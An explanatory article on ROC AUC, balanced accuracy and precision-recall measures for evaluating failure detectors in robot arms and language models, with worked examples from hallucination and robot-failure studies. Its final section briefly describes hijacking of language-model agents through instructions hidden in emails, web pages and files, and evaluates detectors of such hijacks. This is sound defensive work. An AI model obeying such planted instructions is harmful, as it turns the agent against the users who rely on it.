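# ROC AUC as a Measure of Failure Detectors for Robots and Language Models

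## What a failure detector outputs and what the ROC curve measures

A failure detector is a program that gives a run of a robot or language model a numerical failure score, either during the run or after it. A higher score means that failure is more likely, and the detector raises an alarm when the score rises above a chosen threshold. Researchers usually compare detectors by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (ROC AUC, also written AUROC or AUC). ROC AUC measures how well the score ranks failures above successes, and computing it doesn't require choosing a threshold.

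### A robot arm and a language model

Many robot arms now run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. According to *SAFE* (2025), which introduced a detector of the same name, such models succeeded on up to 80 or 90% of attempts at tasks they had trained on and 30 to 60% of attempts at new ones. In a typical failure in its simulations, the gripper fails to pick up the object and the arm goes on to the placing motion anyway. The SAFE detector is a small network that computes one number from the robot model's internal activations at each timestep. If that number passes the threshold, the robot aborts the task or a person takes over.

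A language model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may answer KRAS G12C, which is right, or KRAS G12D, which is wrong, depending only on the random seed. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use this variation to compute a failure score. They sample ten answers to the same question, group the answers that mean the same thing, and compute the entropy over the groups. In the simplest version, the score is $-\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$, where $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$. Ten answers that agree give a score of 0, and an even split between two meanings gives $\ln 2$, about 0.69. A model that repeats the same mistake ten times also gets 0, so the score can only catch errors that vary from sample to sample.

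A language model can also get stuck repeating itself until it reaches its limit on tokens, the word-pieces in which it writes. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) studies detectors for this failure. Its detectors read the model's activations and score each token as the model produces it, so a response of 4,096 tokens gets 4,096 scores. The SAFE detector also produces a stream of scores, whereas semantic entropy produces one score per answer. The definitions below need only one score per run, so they come before the discussion of how to reduce a stream to a single score.

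### Four counts at one threshold

Suppose a robot makes eight complete attempts, called rollouts, at a task, and a failure detector scores each one. Three rollouts fail, with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. Five succeed, with scores of 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A higher score should mean that failure is more likely, but the scores need not be probabilities, as Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in their own definition in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*.

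Put the threshold at 0.6. Three rollouts raise an alarm, the ones at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and every rollout now falls into one of four groups:

- two true positives, failures with an alarm (0.9 and 0.7);
- one false positive, a success with an alarm (0.8);
- one false negative, a failure without an alarm (0.4);
- four true negatives, successes without an alarm (0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1).

Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of failures that raise an alarm, here 2/3. Medical papers call it sensitivity. The false-positive rate is the share of successes that raise an alarm, here 1/5. Precision is the share of alarms that are real failures. It is also 2/3 here, because this example has three alarms and three failures.

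Prevalence is the share of all cases that are failures, 3/8 here. Recall is computed only from the failures and the false-positive rate only from the successes, so neither depends on prevalence. Precision depends on prevalence because it is computed from both groups. The experimenter often chooses the prevalence of a test set. For its real-robot tests, *SAFE* collected 30 failed and 30 successful rollouts on each of 13 tasks, a prevalence of one half, while De Negri and colleagues left their sample unbalanced and found loops in only a few percent of responses.

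With failures that rare, a detector that never fires is right almost every time, so plain accuracy is a poor measure. One alternative is balanced accuracy, which averages recall with the share of successes that raise no alarm. The detector that never fires then gets (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5, the same as random guessing, while the example detector gets (2/3 + 4/5)/2, or about 0.73.

### The curve and its area

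That 0.73 belongs to the threshold of 0.6. Move the threshold to 0.35 and the same detector, with the same scores, has a balanced accuracy of 0.80. The ROC curve removes the dependence on one threshold by using them all. Each threshold gives one operating point, a pair of recall and false-positive rate:

| Threshold | Failures with an alarm | Successes with an alarm | Recall | False-positive rate |
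|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| 0.60 | 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/5 |
| 0.45 | 2 | 2 | 2/3 | 2/5 |
| 0.35 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2/5 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3/5 |
| 0.15 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4/5 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The ROC curve plots recall on the vertical axis against the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis. As the threshold falls, it passes the eight scores one at a time. Each failure it passes moves the curve up by 1/3, and each success moves it right by 1/5, so the curve is a staircase from the bottom left corner to the top right.

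The area under the staircase is the sum of five vertical strips, one for each success, each 1/5 wide. The threshold passes higher scores first, so the height of a strip is the share of failures that score higher than that success. One of the three failures scores higher than the success at 0.8, two score higher than the success at 0.5, and all three score higher than each of the remaining successes. The area is therefore (1/3 + 2/3 + 1 + 1 + 1)/5 = 0.80.

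Counting pairs gives the same number with no plot at all. Three failures and five successes make fifteen pairs of one failure and one success. The failure at 0.9 outscores all five successes, the one at 0.7 outscores four, and the one at 0.4 outscores three, so the detector ranks 12 of the 15 pairs correctly, and 12/15 = 0.80. ROC AUC is thus the chance that a randomly chosen failure outscores a randomly chosen success. For $m$ failures with scores $f_i$ and $n$ successes with scores $g_j$,

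$$\text{ROC AUC} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} S(f_i, g_j),$$

where $S$ is 1 if $f_i > g_j$, 1/2 if the two are equal, and 0 if $f_i < g_j$.

Geometry also explains the half credit for ties. If the failure at 0.4 had scored 0.5, the same as one of the successes, the threshold would pass both at once, and the curve would move diagonally up and to the right. The diagonal would cut a rectangle of area 1/15 in half, and the count would be 12.5 pairs out of 15, or 0.83.

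Ties matter a good deal when the score takes only a few values. *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) gives an example in which one reader rated the CT images of 109 patients, 51 abnormal and 58 normal, on a five-step scale from definitely normal to definitely abnormal. Pairing each abnormal image with each normal one gives 2,958 pairs. The reader rated the abnormal image higher in 2,487 pairs and gave both images the same rating in 310, about one pair in ten. Counting each tie as half gives 2,642 out of 2,958, an area of 0.893.

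A perfect detector has an area of 1. A detector that gives every run the same score gets 0.5 because every pair is tied, and one that scores at random gets 0.5 on average. An area below 0.5 means that successful runs tend to get higher failure scores than failed ones. Real detectors cover most of the range between 0.5 and 1. Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy averaged 0.790 over 30 combinations of model and task, so the wrong answer had the higher entropy in roughly four out of five pairs. In *SAFE*, a score that used only the robot model's least probable output token got 0.50 for one model on familiar tasks.

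Farquhar and colleagues describe the area as the chance that a correct answer gets higher confidence than an incorrect one. Confidence is the failure score with its sign reversed, so this gives the same number. They also mistakenly say the area accounts for both precision and recall. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate, not precision.

Radar engineers developed the ROC curve during the Second World War to judge the detection of enemy objects, which is where the "receiver" in the name comes from. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954), in *The theory of signal detectability*, described the general problem of an observer who sees a varying voltage and must decide whether it is noise alone or a signal plus noise. Peterson and Birdsall belonged to the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan, where Tanner, Swets and Green turned the mathematics into a theory of human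 perception (Acoustics Today, 2021). Green and Swets showed that the area under the curve equals the chance of picking the signal out of a pair of stimuli. Bamber later tied that chance to the Wilcoxon statistic, a standard test of whether one group tends to have larger values than another, and Hanley and McNeil explained both results to radiologists. In machine learning, Bradley (1997), in *The Use of the Area Under the ROC Curve*, ran six learning algorithms on six medical data sets and recommended the area over plain accuracy as a single-number measure. Research on uncertainty in language models adopted the measure, and *SAFE* took its protocol from that research.

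### From a stream of scores to one number

The pair count requires one score per run, but a detector that scores every timestep or token produces many. The usual solution is to keep only the highest score, $\bar{s} = \max_t s_t$.

*SAFE* explains that a rollout can be reduced to its highest score because an alarm may fire at any step. A successful rollout counts as a false positive if its score exceeds the threshold even once, and as a true negative if it never does. For any threshold that stays constant during the run, the highest score is therefore enough to determine whether the run raises an alarm. De Negri and colleagues likewise reduce a response to its highest token score. *Foresight* (2026) uses the same formula on robot tasks with many stages and also reports balanced accuracy at one threshold.

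The maximum score does not record when the alarm was raised. Two failed rollouts with step scores of 0.9, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.9 both enter the ranking at 0.9, but at a threshold of 0.6 the alarm comes at the first step in one and at the last step in the other. When De Negri and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring token of each response in real data, almost every early warning disappeared, but ROC AUC did not change.

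Some detectors, including the baselines in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), compare the threshold with the running sum of all step scores so far. The argument for the maximum still holds, but it applies to the running sum. If the step scores are never negative, the sum never falls, so its maximum is its final value. One of the two versions of the SAFE detector also works this way.

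If the threshold changes during a rollout, the maximum score no longer determines whether a run raises an alarm. Suppose the threshold is 0.4 in the first half and 0.8 in the second. A run that peaks at 0.5 early on raises an alarm and a run that peaks at 0.7 near the end does not, yet the second run ranks as more suspicious because its maximum is higher. *SAFE* computes ROC AUC from the maximum but raises alarms with a threshold that varies over the rollout. Its ROC AUC therefore describes constant-threshold alarms, while its balanced accuracy describes the alarms the robot would actually get. The same problem arises with a rule that requires several high scores in a row, a variant De Negri and colleagues also examine, because a single peak no longer triggers the alarm.

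### What counts as one case

Every quantity so far counts whole rollouts as cases, but a case can be smaller. *FailureSpot* (2026) labels each timestep of a robot's run and marks it as a failure when the robot is no longer making meaningful progress toward its goal. Changing the unit of scoring changes these quantities even when the detector and its scores stay the same.

If a rollout of 100 timesteps goes wrong after step 60 and a detector fires only on the last 20 steps, recall depends on the unit being counted. Counted by rollout, there is one failure and the detector caught it, so recall is 100%. Counted by timestep, there are 60 normal cases and 40 failing ones, and the detector caught 20 of the failing ones, so recall is 50%. The unit also changes what a false-positive rate means. A rate of 1% per token gives about 41 false alarms in a healthy response of 4,096 tokens, while a rate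 of 1% per response leaves 99 in 100 healthy responses without any alarm.

Researchers can also evaluate a detector on a different unit from the one it scores. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) score every token of a long answer but compute ROC AUC over entities, such as names, dates and citations. Each entity takes the highest score among its tokens. Their best detector reached 0.90 on Llama-3.3-70B, so in nine pairs out of ten, an entity that a web search failed to support outscored one that it did support. An adapted form of semantic entropy reached 0.71 on the same test. This result is not directly comparable with the 0.790 that Farquhar and colleagues reported for semantic entropy, because they ranked mostly sentence-length answers instead of entities inside long answers, and used different models and questions.

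## The case for comparing detectors by ROC AUC

A group that builds a failure detector usually doesn't know who will run it. A hospital might want a person to check any answer with even a slight chance of being wrong, while a warehouse might accept a few dropped boxes to avoid stopping the line for false alarms. They would choose different thresholds, so a comparison at one user's threshold might be of little use to the other. ROC AUC covers all thresholds, so the group can publish a comparison before any user has chosen one. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports ROC AUC because it "evaluates ranking quality across all thresholds". Two of the detectors in that paper tied on accuracy at 93.1% but had different ROC AUCs.

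Detectors also produce scores in different units. Semantic entropy over ten answers ranges from 0 to $\ln 10$, about 2.3. One version of the SAFE detector outputs a number between 0 and 1, the other outputs a running sum that grows over the rollout, and several methods it is compared with output distances between activation vectors. No single threshold would suit them all. ROC AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so applying any strictly increasing function, such as a logarithm, leaves it unchanged. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) chose it in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty* because it is "agnostic to the absolute scale of the uncertainty scores".

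One alternative is to require every detector to output a probability and then grade the probabilities. The Brier score, for example, averages the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 0 or 1. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) argued in *Semantic Uncertainty* that this doesn't work for free-form answers. A language model assigns a probability to one string of tokens, but "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are all the same answer. Computing the probability of the answer would mean adding up the probabilities of every possible phrasing, which is intractable. ROC AUC avoids this problem because it uses only the ranking of the scores, but for the same reason it can't detect badly scaled scores. A detector that gives every failure 0.51 and every success 0.49 gets a perfect ROC AUC of 1, even if its scores are supposed to be probabilities.

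### When prevalence doesn't matter

The other main argument is that ROC AUC doesn't depend on how common failures are. This is true as long as the distribution of scores among failures, $F$, and the distribution among successes, $G$, both stay the same when prevalence changes, but that condition is easy to violate. It is sufficient because ROC AUC compares a random draw from $F$ with a random draw from $G$. In the earlier example with three failures and five successes, replacing each success with ten copies of itself lowers prevalence from 3/8 to 3/53. The detector then ranks 120 of 150 pairs correctly instead of 12 of 15, so the area is still 0.80.

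This makes it easier to compare results across test sets. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports both ROC AUC and AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against recall, for several detectors. With Llama 3.2 3B, semantic entropy had a ROC AUC of 0.884 on the trivia questions of TriviaQA and 0.688 on a set of medical questions, but its AUPRC rose from 0.767 to 0.866. The model got 36% of the trivia questions wrong and 78% of the medical ones, and a random score has an AUPRC roughly equal to prevalence, so even a useless detector would get about 0.78 on the medical questions. The ROC AUC is the better measure of how well semantic entropy separates right answers from wrong ones in each subject, and it shows that the separation is worse on the medical questions.

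$F$ and $G$ stay the same, apart from random variation, if an experimenter balances a test set by discarding successes at random. They often change if the robot improves or the mix of tasks shifts.

Suppose a detector scores successes at 0.1 and failures at 0.3 on task A, and successes at 0.5 and failures at 0.7 on task B. The robot attempts each task 100 times and fails half the time on both. The detector misranks a failure and a success only when the failure comes from A and the success from B. This happens in a quarter of all pairs, so ROC AUC is 0.75. Suppose retraining then cuts the robot's failures on task B to 10 in 100, and the detector still gives the same four scores. Of the 60 failures, 50 now come from A, and of the 140 successes, 90 come from B. The detector therefore misranks 4,500 of 8,400 pairs, and its ROC AUC falls to 0.46, worse than chance. If the failure rate had dropped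 to 10% on both tasks, ROC AUC would have stayed at 0.75. The condition has to hold for the pooled scores, not just within each task.

### ROC AUC in hallucination detection

Two papers on semantic entropy did much to establish ROC AUC as a measure for language models. Kuhn and colleagues followed earlier work on uncertainty, including a benchmark on diagnosing diabetic eye disease, in using it to measure how well a score predicts that an answer is wrong. They used OPT, an open model with 30 billion parameters. Semantic entropy reached an ROC AUC of 0.83 on TriviaQA, where the model answered 50.6% of questions correctly, and 0.77 on CoQA, where the model can consult a passage and answered 82.3% correctly. They also tried counting the different meanings among ten sampled answers, which gave 0.79 and 0.66. ROC AUC can compare the count with the entropy, even though they have different units,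 because it depends only on how each score ranks the answers.

In a 2024 follow-up, Farquhar and colleagues compared semantic entropy, which had an average ROC AUC of 0.790, with three alternatives. Ordinary entropy, which treats different wordings as different answers, scored 0.691. Asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's activations scored 0.687. Semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across three model families and sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

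They also reported a measure based on refusing the most suspicious questions and computing the model's accuracy on the rest. It is closer to what a user would experience, but they point out that it is more sensitive to the model's overall accuracy. A better model can raise it without any improvement in the detector, which is an argument for using ROC AUC to compare detectors across models.

Later papers still use ROC AUC. Wang and colleagues proposed a score based on how many independent directions a model's activations span over ten sampled answers. Its ROC AUC, averaged over four question sets, was 0.764 on Llama-2-7B, 0.755 on Llama-2-13B and 0.777 on Mistral-7B, compared with 0.759, 0.750 and 0.774 for semantic entropy. The score came first in 8 of 12 combinations of model and question set, but each time by less than 0.01, which could easily be sampling error.

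*Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (Phillips, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found larger differences. The researchers tested seven models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on TriviaQA and on open-ended questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on academic subjects. The "correctness probe" is a simple classifier that uses the model's activations to predict, before the model answers, whether the answer will be right. The researchers' own method uses a small network to predict how widely the model's answers will vary in meaning.

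| Detector | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, 32 sampled answers | 0.804 | 0.663 |
| Correctness probe | 0.771 | 0.679 |
| Phillips and colleagues' method | 0.708 | 0.623 |

The top two detectors switch places between the question sets, so no single detector is best even with one measure and the same seven models. The table also omits how much computation each detector needs. Semantic entropy requires generating 32 answers and comparing them, while the other two need only a single pass through the model.

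The highest values come from *MULTIHALUDET* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026), whose detector combines activations from many layers. It reached 0.983 on TriviaQA and between 0.984 and 0.986 on HaluEval, a set of correct and hallucinated answers. The 0.983 is not comparable to the 0.804 in the table, although both papers used TriviaQA, because Phillips and colleagues scored each model on its own answers, whereas Alvi and colleagues used the reference answer to each question as the correct case and a wrong answer written by another model, Gemma-2-2B, as the failure.

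Half of their cases are therefore failures by construction, which is not in itself a problem for ROC AUC. But Gemma wrote only one of the two halves, so a detector could rank many pairs correctly by recognising Gemma's text, whether or not it could recognise errors. The construction of the test set thus changes $F$ and $G$ themselves. When Alvi and colleagues translated the questions and answers into Amharic, a language that the underlying models handle poorly, the values fell to between 0.73 and 0.79.

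### SAFE and the move to robots

*SAFE* brought this style of evaluation to vision-language-action models. It started from a two-dimensional map of one robot model's activations. Failed rollouts from different tasks fell in the same region of the map, and successful rollouts fell outside it. This suggested that a detector trained on some tasks might also work on tasks not included in its training. Most earlier robot detectors had to be trained separately for each task.

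The SAFE detector takes its activations from the model's final layer, just before the model turns them into movements. The running-sum version is a two-layer perceptron, a simple feed-forward network, and the other version is a small recurrent network (an LSTM), which carries information from one timestep to the next. Both learn from successful and failed rollouts, each with a single label, so nobody has to mark when a failure began. Training pushes the score up at every timestep of a failed rollout and down at every timestep of a successful one. The detector adds less than a millisecond per step.

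The simulated tests used four combinations of robot model and benchmark. OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST ran on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long manipulation tasks, with 50 rollouts per task. A reproduction of π0 ran on SimplerEnv, with four tasks for each of two robot types and 100 rollouts per task. The researchers held out three LIBERO tasks and one SimplerEnv task per robot type, trained the detectors on the others, and repeated this with three random splits.

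They compared SAFE with more than a dozen other scores. Some came directly from language-model research, including output token probabilities and a version of semantic entropy that groups sampled movements instead of answers. The best baseline on average used cosine distance to measure how far the current activations were from stored activations of successful rollouts and how close they were to those of failed ones. The values below are ROC AUCs on the held-out tasks, in percent, computed from the highest score in each rollout. The researchers first cut all LIBERO rollouts of a task to the same length, so that a detector couldn't do well just by counting steps.

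| Detector | OpenVLA, LIBERO | π0-FAST, LIBERO | π0, LIBERO | π0 reproduction, SimplerEnv | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, recurrent | 72.5 | 84.5 | 71.1 | 80.1 | 77.0 |
| SAFE, perceptron | 73.5 | 80.4 | 73.3 | 84.8 | 78.0 |
| Cosine distance | 69.5 | 84.6 | 70.3 | 71.3 | 73.9 |

The robot models succeeded on 53.7%, 60.2% and 85.2% of their LIBERO rollouts, in column order. Such different failure rates would make an average of precision hard to interpret, but an average of ROC AUC is easier because chance is 50 in every column.

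Most of SAFE's lead comes from SimplerEnv, where the perceptron version beats cosine distance by 13.5 points. Its average lead over the three LIBERO columns is only 0.9 points, and on π0-FAST it scores 4 points lower. Two other baselines each beat both versions of SAFE on one LIBERO column. A measure of disagreement between successive movement plans got 85.3 on π0-FAST, and the variation in sampled gripper commands got 75.2 on π0. Both need several sampled plans at every step, which slows down a real robot. The evidence therefore supports SAFE as a detector that needs little computation and does reasonably well everywhere, but the evidence that it is the best detector for any particular robot is much weaker.

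On a real Franka arm running a version of π0-FAST, the perceptron version scored 86.8 on tasks it had trained on and 64.2 on new ones. It still came first on the new tasks, where the best baseline scored 60.3. The researchers suggest that failures on their 13 real tasks were too varied to share a pattern in the activations.

*SAFE* supplements ROC AUC with a second evaluation in which detectors raise actual alarms. Conformal prediction sets the alarm thresholds by calibrating them on successful rollouts. The paper reports recall, false-positive rate, balanced accuracy and average detection time, counting a missed failure as detected at the end of the rollout. In plots of balanced accuracy against detection time, SAFE did best in two of the four simulated settings and roughly matched the best baseline in the other two.

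Other robotics groups have evaluated detectors in a similar way. In *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee and Har (2026) make small random changes to a robot model's weights and use the disagreement between five copies as the failure score. They, too, compute ROC AUC from the highest score in each rollout and report balanced accuracy and detection time alongside it.

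Other measures besides ROC AUC also avoid the need to choose a threshold, though. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) wanted to avoid that choice in *VLA-FAIL*, and they instead reported the area under the precision-recall curve and a new area measure that includes detection time.

### Test sets with plenty of failures

The balanced real-robot set in *SAFE* is close to ideal for measuring a ranking. Each task has 30 successes and 30 failures, which give 900 pairs of one success and one failure. If the robot succeeded 98% of the time, 60 rollouts would contain about one failure and give only about 59 pairs, all involving the same failed rollout.

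Including equal numbers of failures and successes from every task also prevents a detector from getting a good pooled ROC AUC just by giving every rollout of the harder tasks a high score. The failures and the successes then contain the same mix of tasks, so a score that depends only on the task gets exactly 0.5. Anything above 0.5 has to come from differences between rollouts of the same task.

The researchers also left out a SimplerEnv task, picking up a Coke can, because the robot model succeeded on it 98% of the time. With 100 rollouts per task, there would be about two failures. The ROC AUC would then be the average of two numbers, the share of successes that each failure outscored, and one unusual failure could change it by as much as 0.5. With no failures, it would be undefined.

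Language-model researchers have the same problem when correct answers are scarce. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) reports no ROC AUC for Llama 3.3 70B on questions about long texts, because every labelled answer was a hallucination. In *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026), two small models answered 12 and 5 of 200 trivia questions correctly. A simple word-overlap score ranked first on one model and semantic entropy ranked first on the other, but with so few correct answers, the confidence intervals were up to 0.36 wide.

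Leaving out the Coke task was therefore sensible, and other studies have made similar choices. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the passages supplied with some of their questions, because recent models that had them made too few mistakes to study. Lee and Har moved objects and changed the scenes in their simulations, and in three of the altered sets the robot succeeded on only 43.8%, 32.8% and 21.0% of attempts. Researchers who want to study failures have to find or cause them, and ROC AUC lets them do so without reproducing the failure rate users would see.

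But a customer is more likely to deploy the robot that succeeds 98% of the time, and ROC AUC doesn't show what share of the detector's alarms would be false. Suppose that at some threshold a detector catches 80% of failures and raises an alarm on 20% of successes. On one of SAFE's real-robot tasks, with 30 failed and 30 successful rollouts, that would mean 24 real alarms and 6 false ones. With the same ROC curve, it would mean 16 real alarms and 196 false ones over 1,000 rollouts of a robot that fails 2% of the time.

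Even that comparison assumes that a good robot's rare failures get the same scores as a poor robot's common ones, which may not be true. Annotators who watched *SAFE*'s failed rollouts found some in which the robot seemed to be doing fine but ran out of time. *SAFE* suggests that such failures are hard for any detector to catch, and that they explain why all detectors performed poorly on some benchmarks. If engineers fixed the dropped objects and frozen arms first, these timeouts would make up more of the remaining failures, $F$ would shift towards lower scores, and ROC AUC would fall. A value measured on 30 successes and 30 failures before those fixes can't rule that out. Checking would require failures from the improved robot, and at a 2% failure rate, it would take about 1,500 rollouts to collect 30.

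## The case for precision and recall when failures are rare

ROC AUC doesn't measure the fraction of a detector's alarms that are false, which anyone responding to them soon notices. Supporters of precision-recall measures therefore argue that it is a poor summary for any robot or language model that seldom fails.

### Precision from recall, false-positive rate and prevalence

Suppose a share $\pi$ of $N$ rollouts fail. A detector with recall $R$ and false-positive rate $F$ raises an alarm on $\pi R N$ failures and $(1-\pi) F N$ successes. Dividing the real alarms by all the alarms cancels $N$:

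$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi) F}.$$

A detector with a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 would give these results over 100,000 rollouts:

| Prevalence | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 2,500 | 0.95 |
| 2% | 1,800 | 4,900 | 0.27 |
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 0.018 |

All three rows are the same point on the same ROC curve. The number of real alarms per false alarm is $\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \cdot \frac{R}{F}$, and $R/F$ is 18 here. At 2% prevalence there are 49 successes for every failure, so the detector gives 18/49, or about 0.37, real alarms per false one. For half of its alarms to be real, its false-positive rate would have to fall to 1.8% at this prevalence and to 0.09% at 0.1% prevalence.

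Raising recall improves precision much less than lowering the false-positive rate does. At 2% prevalence, catching every failure would raise the detector's precision only from 0.27 to 0.29, while halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 0.42.

Computer security researchers faced this problem long before roboticists did. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network that writes a million log records a day and has two intrusions a day, each affecting about ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events, of which two are intrusions. If a detector catches every intrusion and has a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, 58% of its alarms are still real. But a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 produces about 100 false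 alarms a day, which lowers precision to around 2% even with perfect recall. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, rather than missed intrusions, limit an intrusion detector's performance.

The 1999 paper expressed doubt that any detector could reach a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 and still catch more than half of intrusions. A longer version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), compared this requirement with published tests. A few systems came close to meeting it, but several others had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high. Only between one in ten and one in a thousand of their alarms would have been real.

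Axelsson's argument is weaker where it depends on how people respond to false alarms. Axelsson assumed that a security officer would start ignoring the alarms if half of them were false, but knew of no experiments on this in computer security and relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants. Someone who only has to glance at a robot's camera feed might put up with many more false alarms than that, though this would not change Axelsson's arithmetic.

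### The area under the precision-recall curve

Researchers usually estimate AUPRC by average precision, which weights the precision at each threshold by the increase in recall since the previous one:

$$\text{AP} = \sum_k (R_k - R_{k-1})\, P_k.$$

Recall increases only when the threshold drops to a failure's score, so if no scores are tied, average precision is the mean of the precisions at the failures' scores. In the earlier example, three failures scored 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and five successes scored 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Catching one failure takes one alarm, catching two takes three, and catching all three takes five. The average precision is therefore (1 + 2/3 + 3/5)/3, or 0.76. If we replace each success with ten copies, ROC AUC stays at 0.80, but the three precisions become 1, 2/12 and 3/23, and average precision falls to 0.43.

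A random score flags the same share of failures as of successes, so the chance level of AUPRC equals the prevalence, which is 0.375 for the eight rollouts and 0.057 for the 53. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of a rare heart condition, points out that a perfect ranking has an average precision of 1 at any prevalence, so the maximum doesn't change.

*The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006) shows that, on a given test set, one detector's ROC curve lies on or above another's everywhere if and only if its precision-recall curve does too. If detector A's false-positive rate is no higher than detector B's at every level of recall, then at equal recall A catches the same number of failures as B with no more false alarms, so A's precision is at least as high. The same reasoning works in reverse. When one detector's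 curve lies on or above the other's everywhere, the areas under the two kinds of curve can't rank the detectors in opposite orders, however rare the failures are.

If two detectors' ROC curves cross, the detector with the higher ROC AUC can have a much lower AUPRC. Davis and Goadrich gave an example with 20 positive cases and 2,000 negative ones. One ranking placed more than half of the positives near the top and had a ROC AUC of 0.813 and an AUPRC of 0.514. The other placed the positives higher overall but had few near the top, and it had a ROC AUC of 0.875 and an AUPRC of 0.038.

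They also warned against joining points on a precision-recall curve with straight lines, although this is fine on a ROC curve. In one of their examples, the curve had a single measured point, with precision 1 at recall 0.02. A straight line from there to the end of the curve gave an area of 0.50, while the correct area was 0.031. Average precision avoids this problem because it is a sum over measured points.

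Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) make perhaps the best-known case for precision and recall in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. They simulated a classifier with a recall of 0.5 and a false-positive rate of 0.16. About 75% of its positive predictions were right when there were equal numbers of positives and negatives, but only about 25% were right when there were ten times as many negatives as positives. They also simulated two classifiers with the same ROC AUC but different precision among the highest scores.

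Their real example was five programs that search DNA for microRNA genes, which produce short regulatory molecules. One test used 13,555 candidates from a worm's genome, of which 111 were known genes, so the chance level of AUPRC was 0.008.

| Program | ROC AUC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| RNAmicro | 0.886 | 0.054 |
| MiRFinder | 0.772 | 0.106 |
| ProMiR | 0.711 | 0.035 |
| miPred | 0.707 | 0.024 |
| RNAfold | 0.706 | 0.015 |

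A biologist who could check only the most promising candidates would probably prefer MiRFinder, although its ROC AUC is 0.11 lower than RNAmicro's. The table also shows that a ROC AUC of 0.886 guarantees little at this prevalence.

However, much of Saito and Rehmsmeier's argument is about how people read the plots. A false-positive rate of 0.16 looks small on a ROC plot, and a reader can easily forget how many negatives it applies to. Anyone who knows the prevalence can calculate the 75% and the 25% from the ROC curve using the formula above, but not from ROC AUC, because the area alone doesn't determine the recall and false-positive rate at any threshold.

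### Detectors of hijacked language-model agents

An attacker can hijack a language-model agent by hiding instructions in the emails, web pages and files it reads through software tools. Several groups have built detectors that look for signs of hijacking in the record of the agent's tool calls. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of such detectors. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases, and none of the evaluations varied that share. Hijacks are probably much rarer in real use, though nobody knows how rare.

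Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic agent runs. One was a logistic regression that used the number of calls to each tool and ten other features, such as the length of the run. They chose its threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. On a test set of 831 hijacked runs and 825 others, it had a ROC AUC of 0.879, a recall of 0.771 and a false-positive rate of 0.192.

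About 80% of the detector's alarms on that test set were real. If only 2% of runs were hijacked, its precision would be 7.6%, or 12.2 false alarms for every real one. A security team auditing 1,000 runs at that rate would get about 203 alarms and find 15 of the 20 hijacked runs. If 0.1% of runs were hijacked, precision would be 0.40%.

Precision also depended heavily on the kind of harmless run. The test set included 225 hard negatives, which are harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks. The detector raised an alarm on 38.7% of these, compared with 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 0.117 if all harmless runs were ordinary, 0.039 if they were all hard negatives, and 0.076 with the test set's mix. Harder negatives change both AUPRC and ROC AUC, so this is not a reason to prefer AUPRC, but a precision figure is hard to interpret without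 a description of the negatives.

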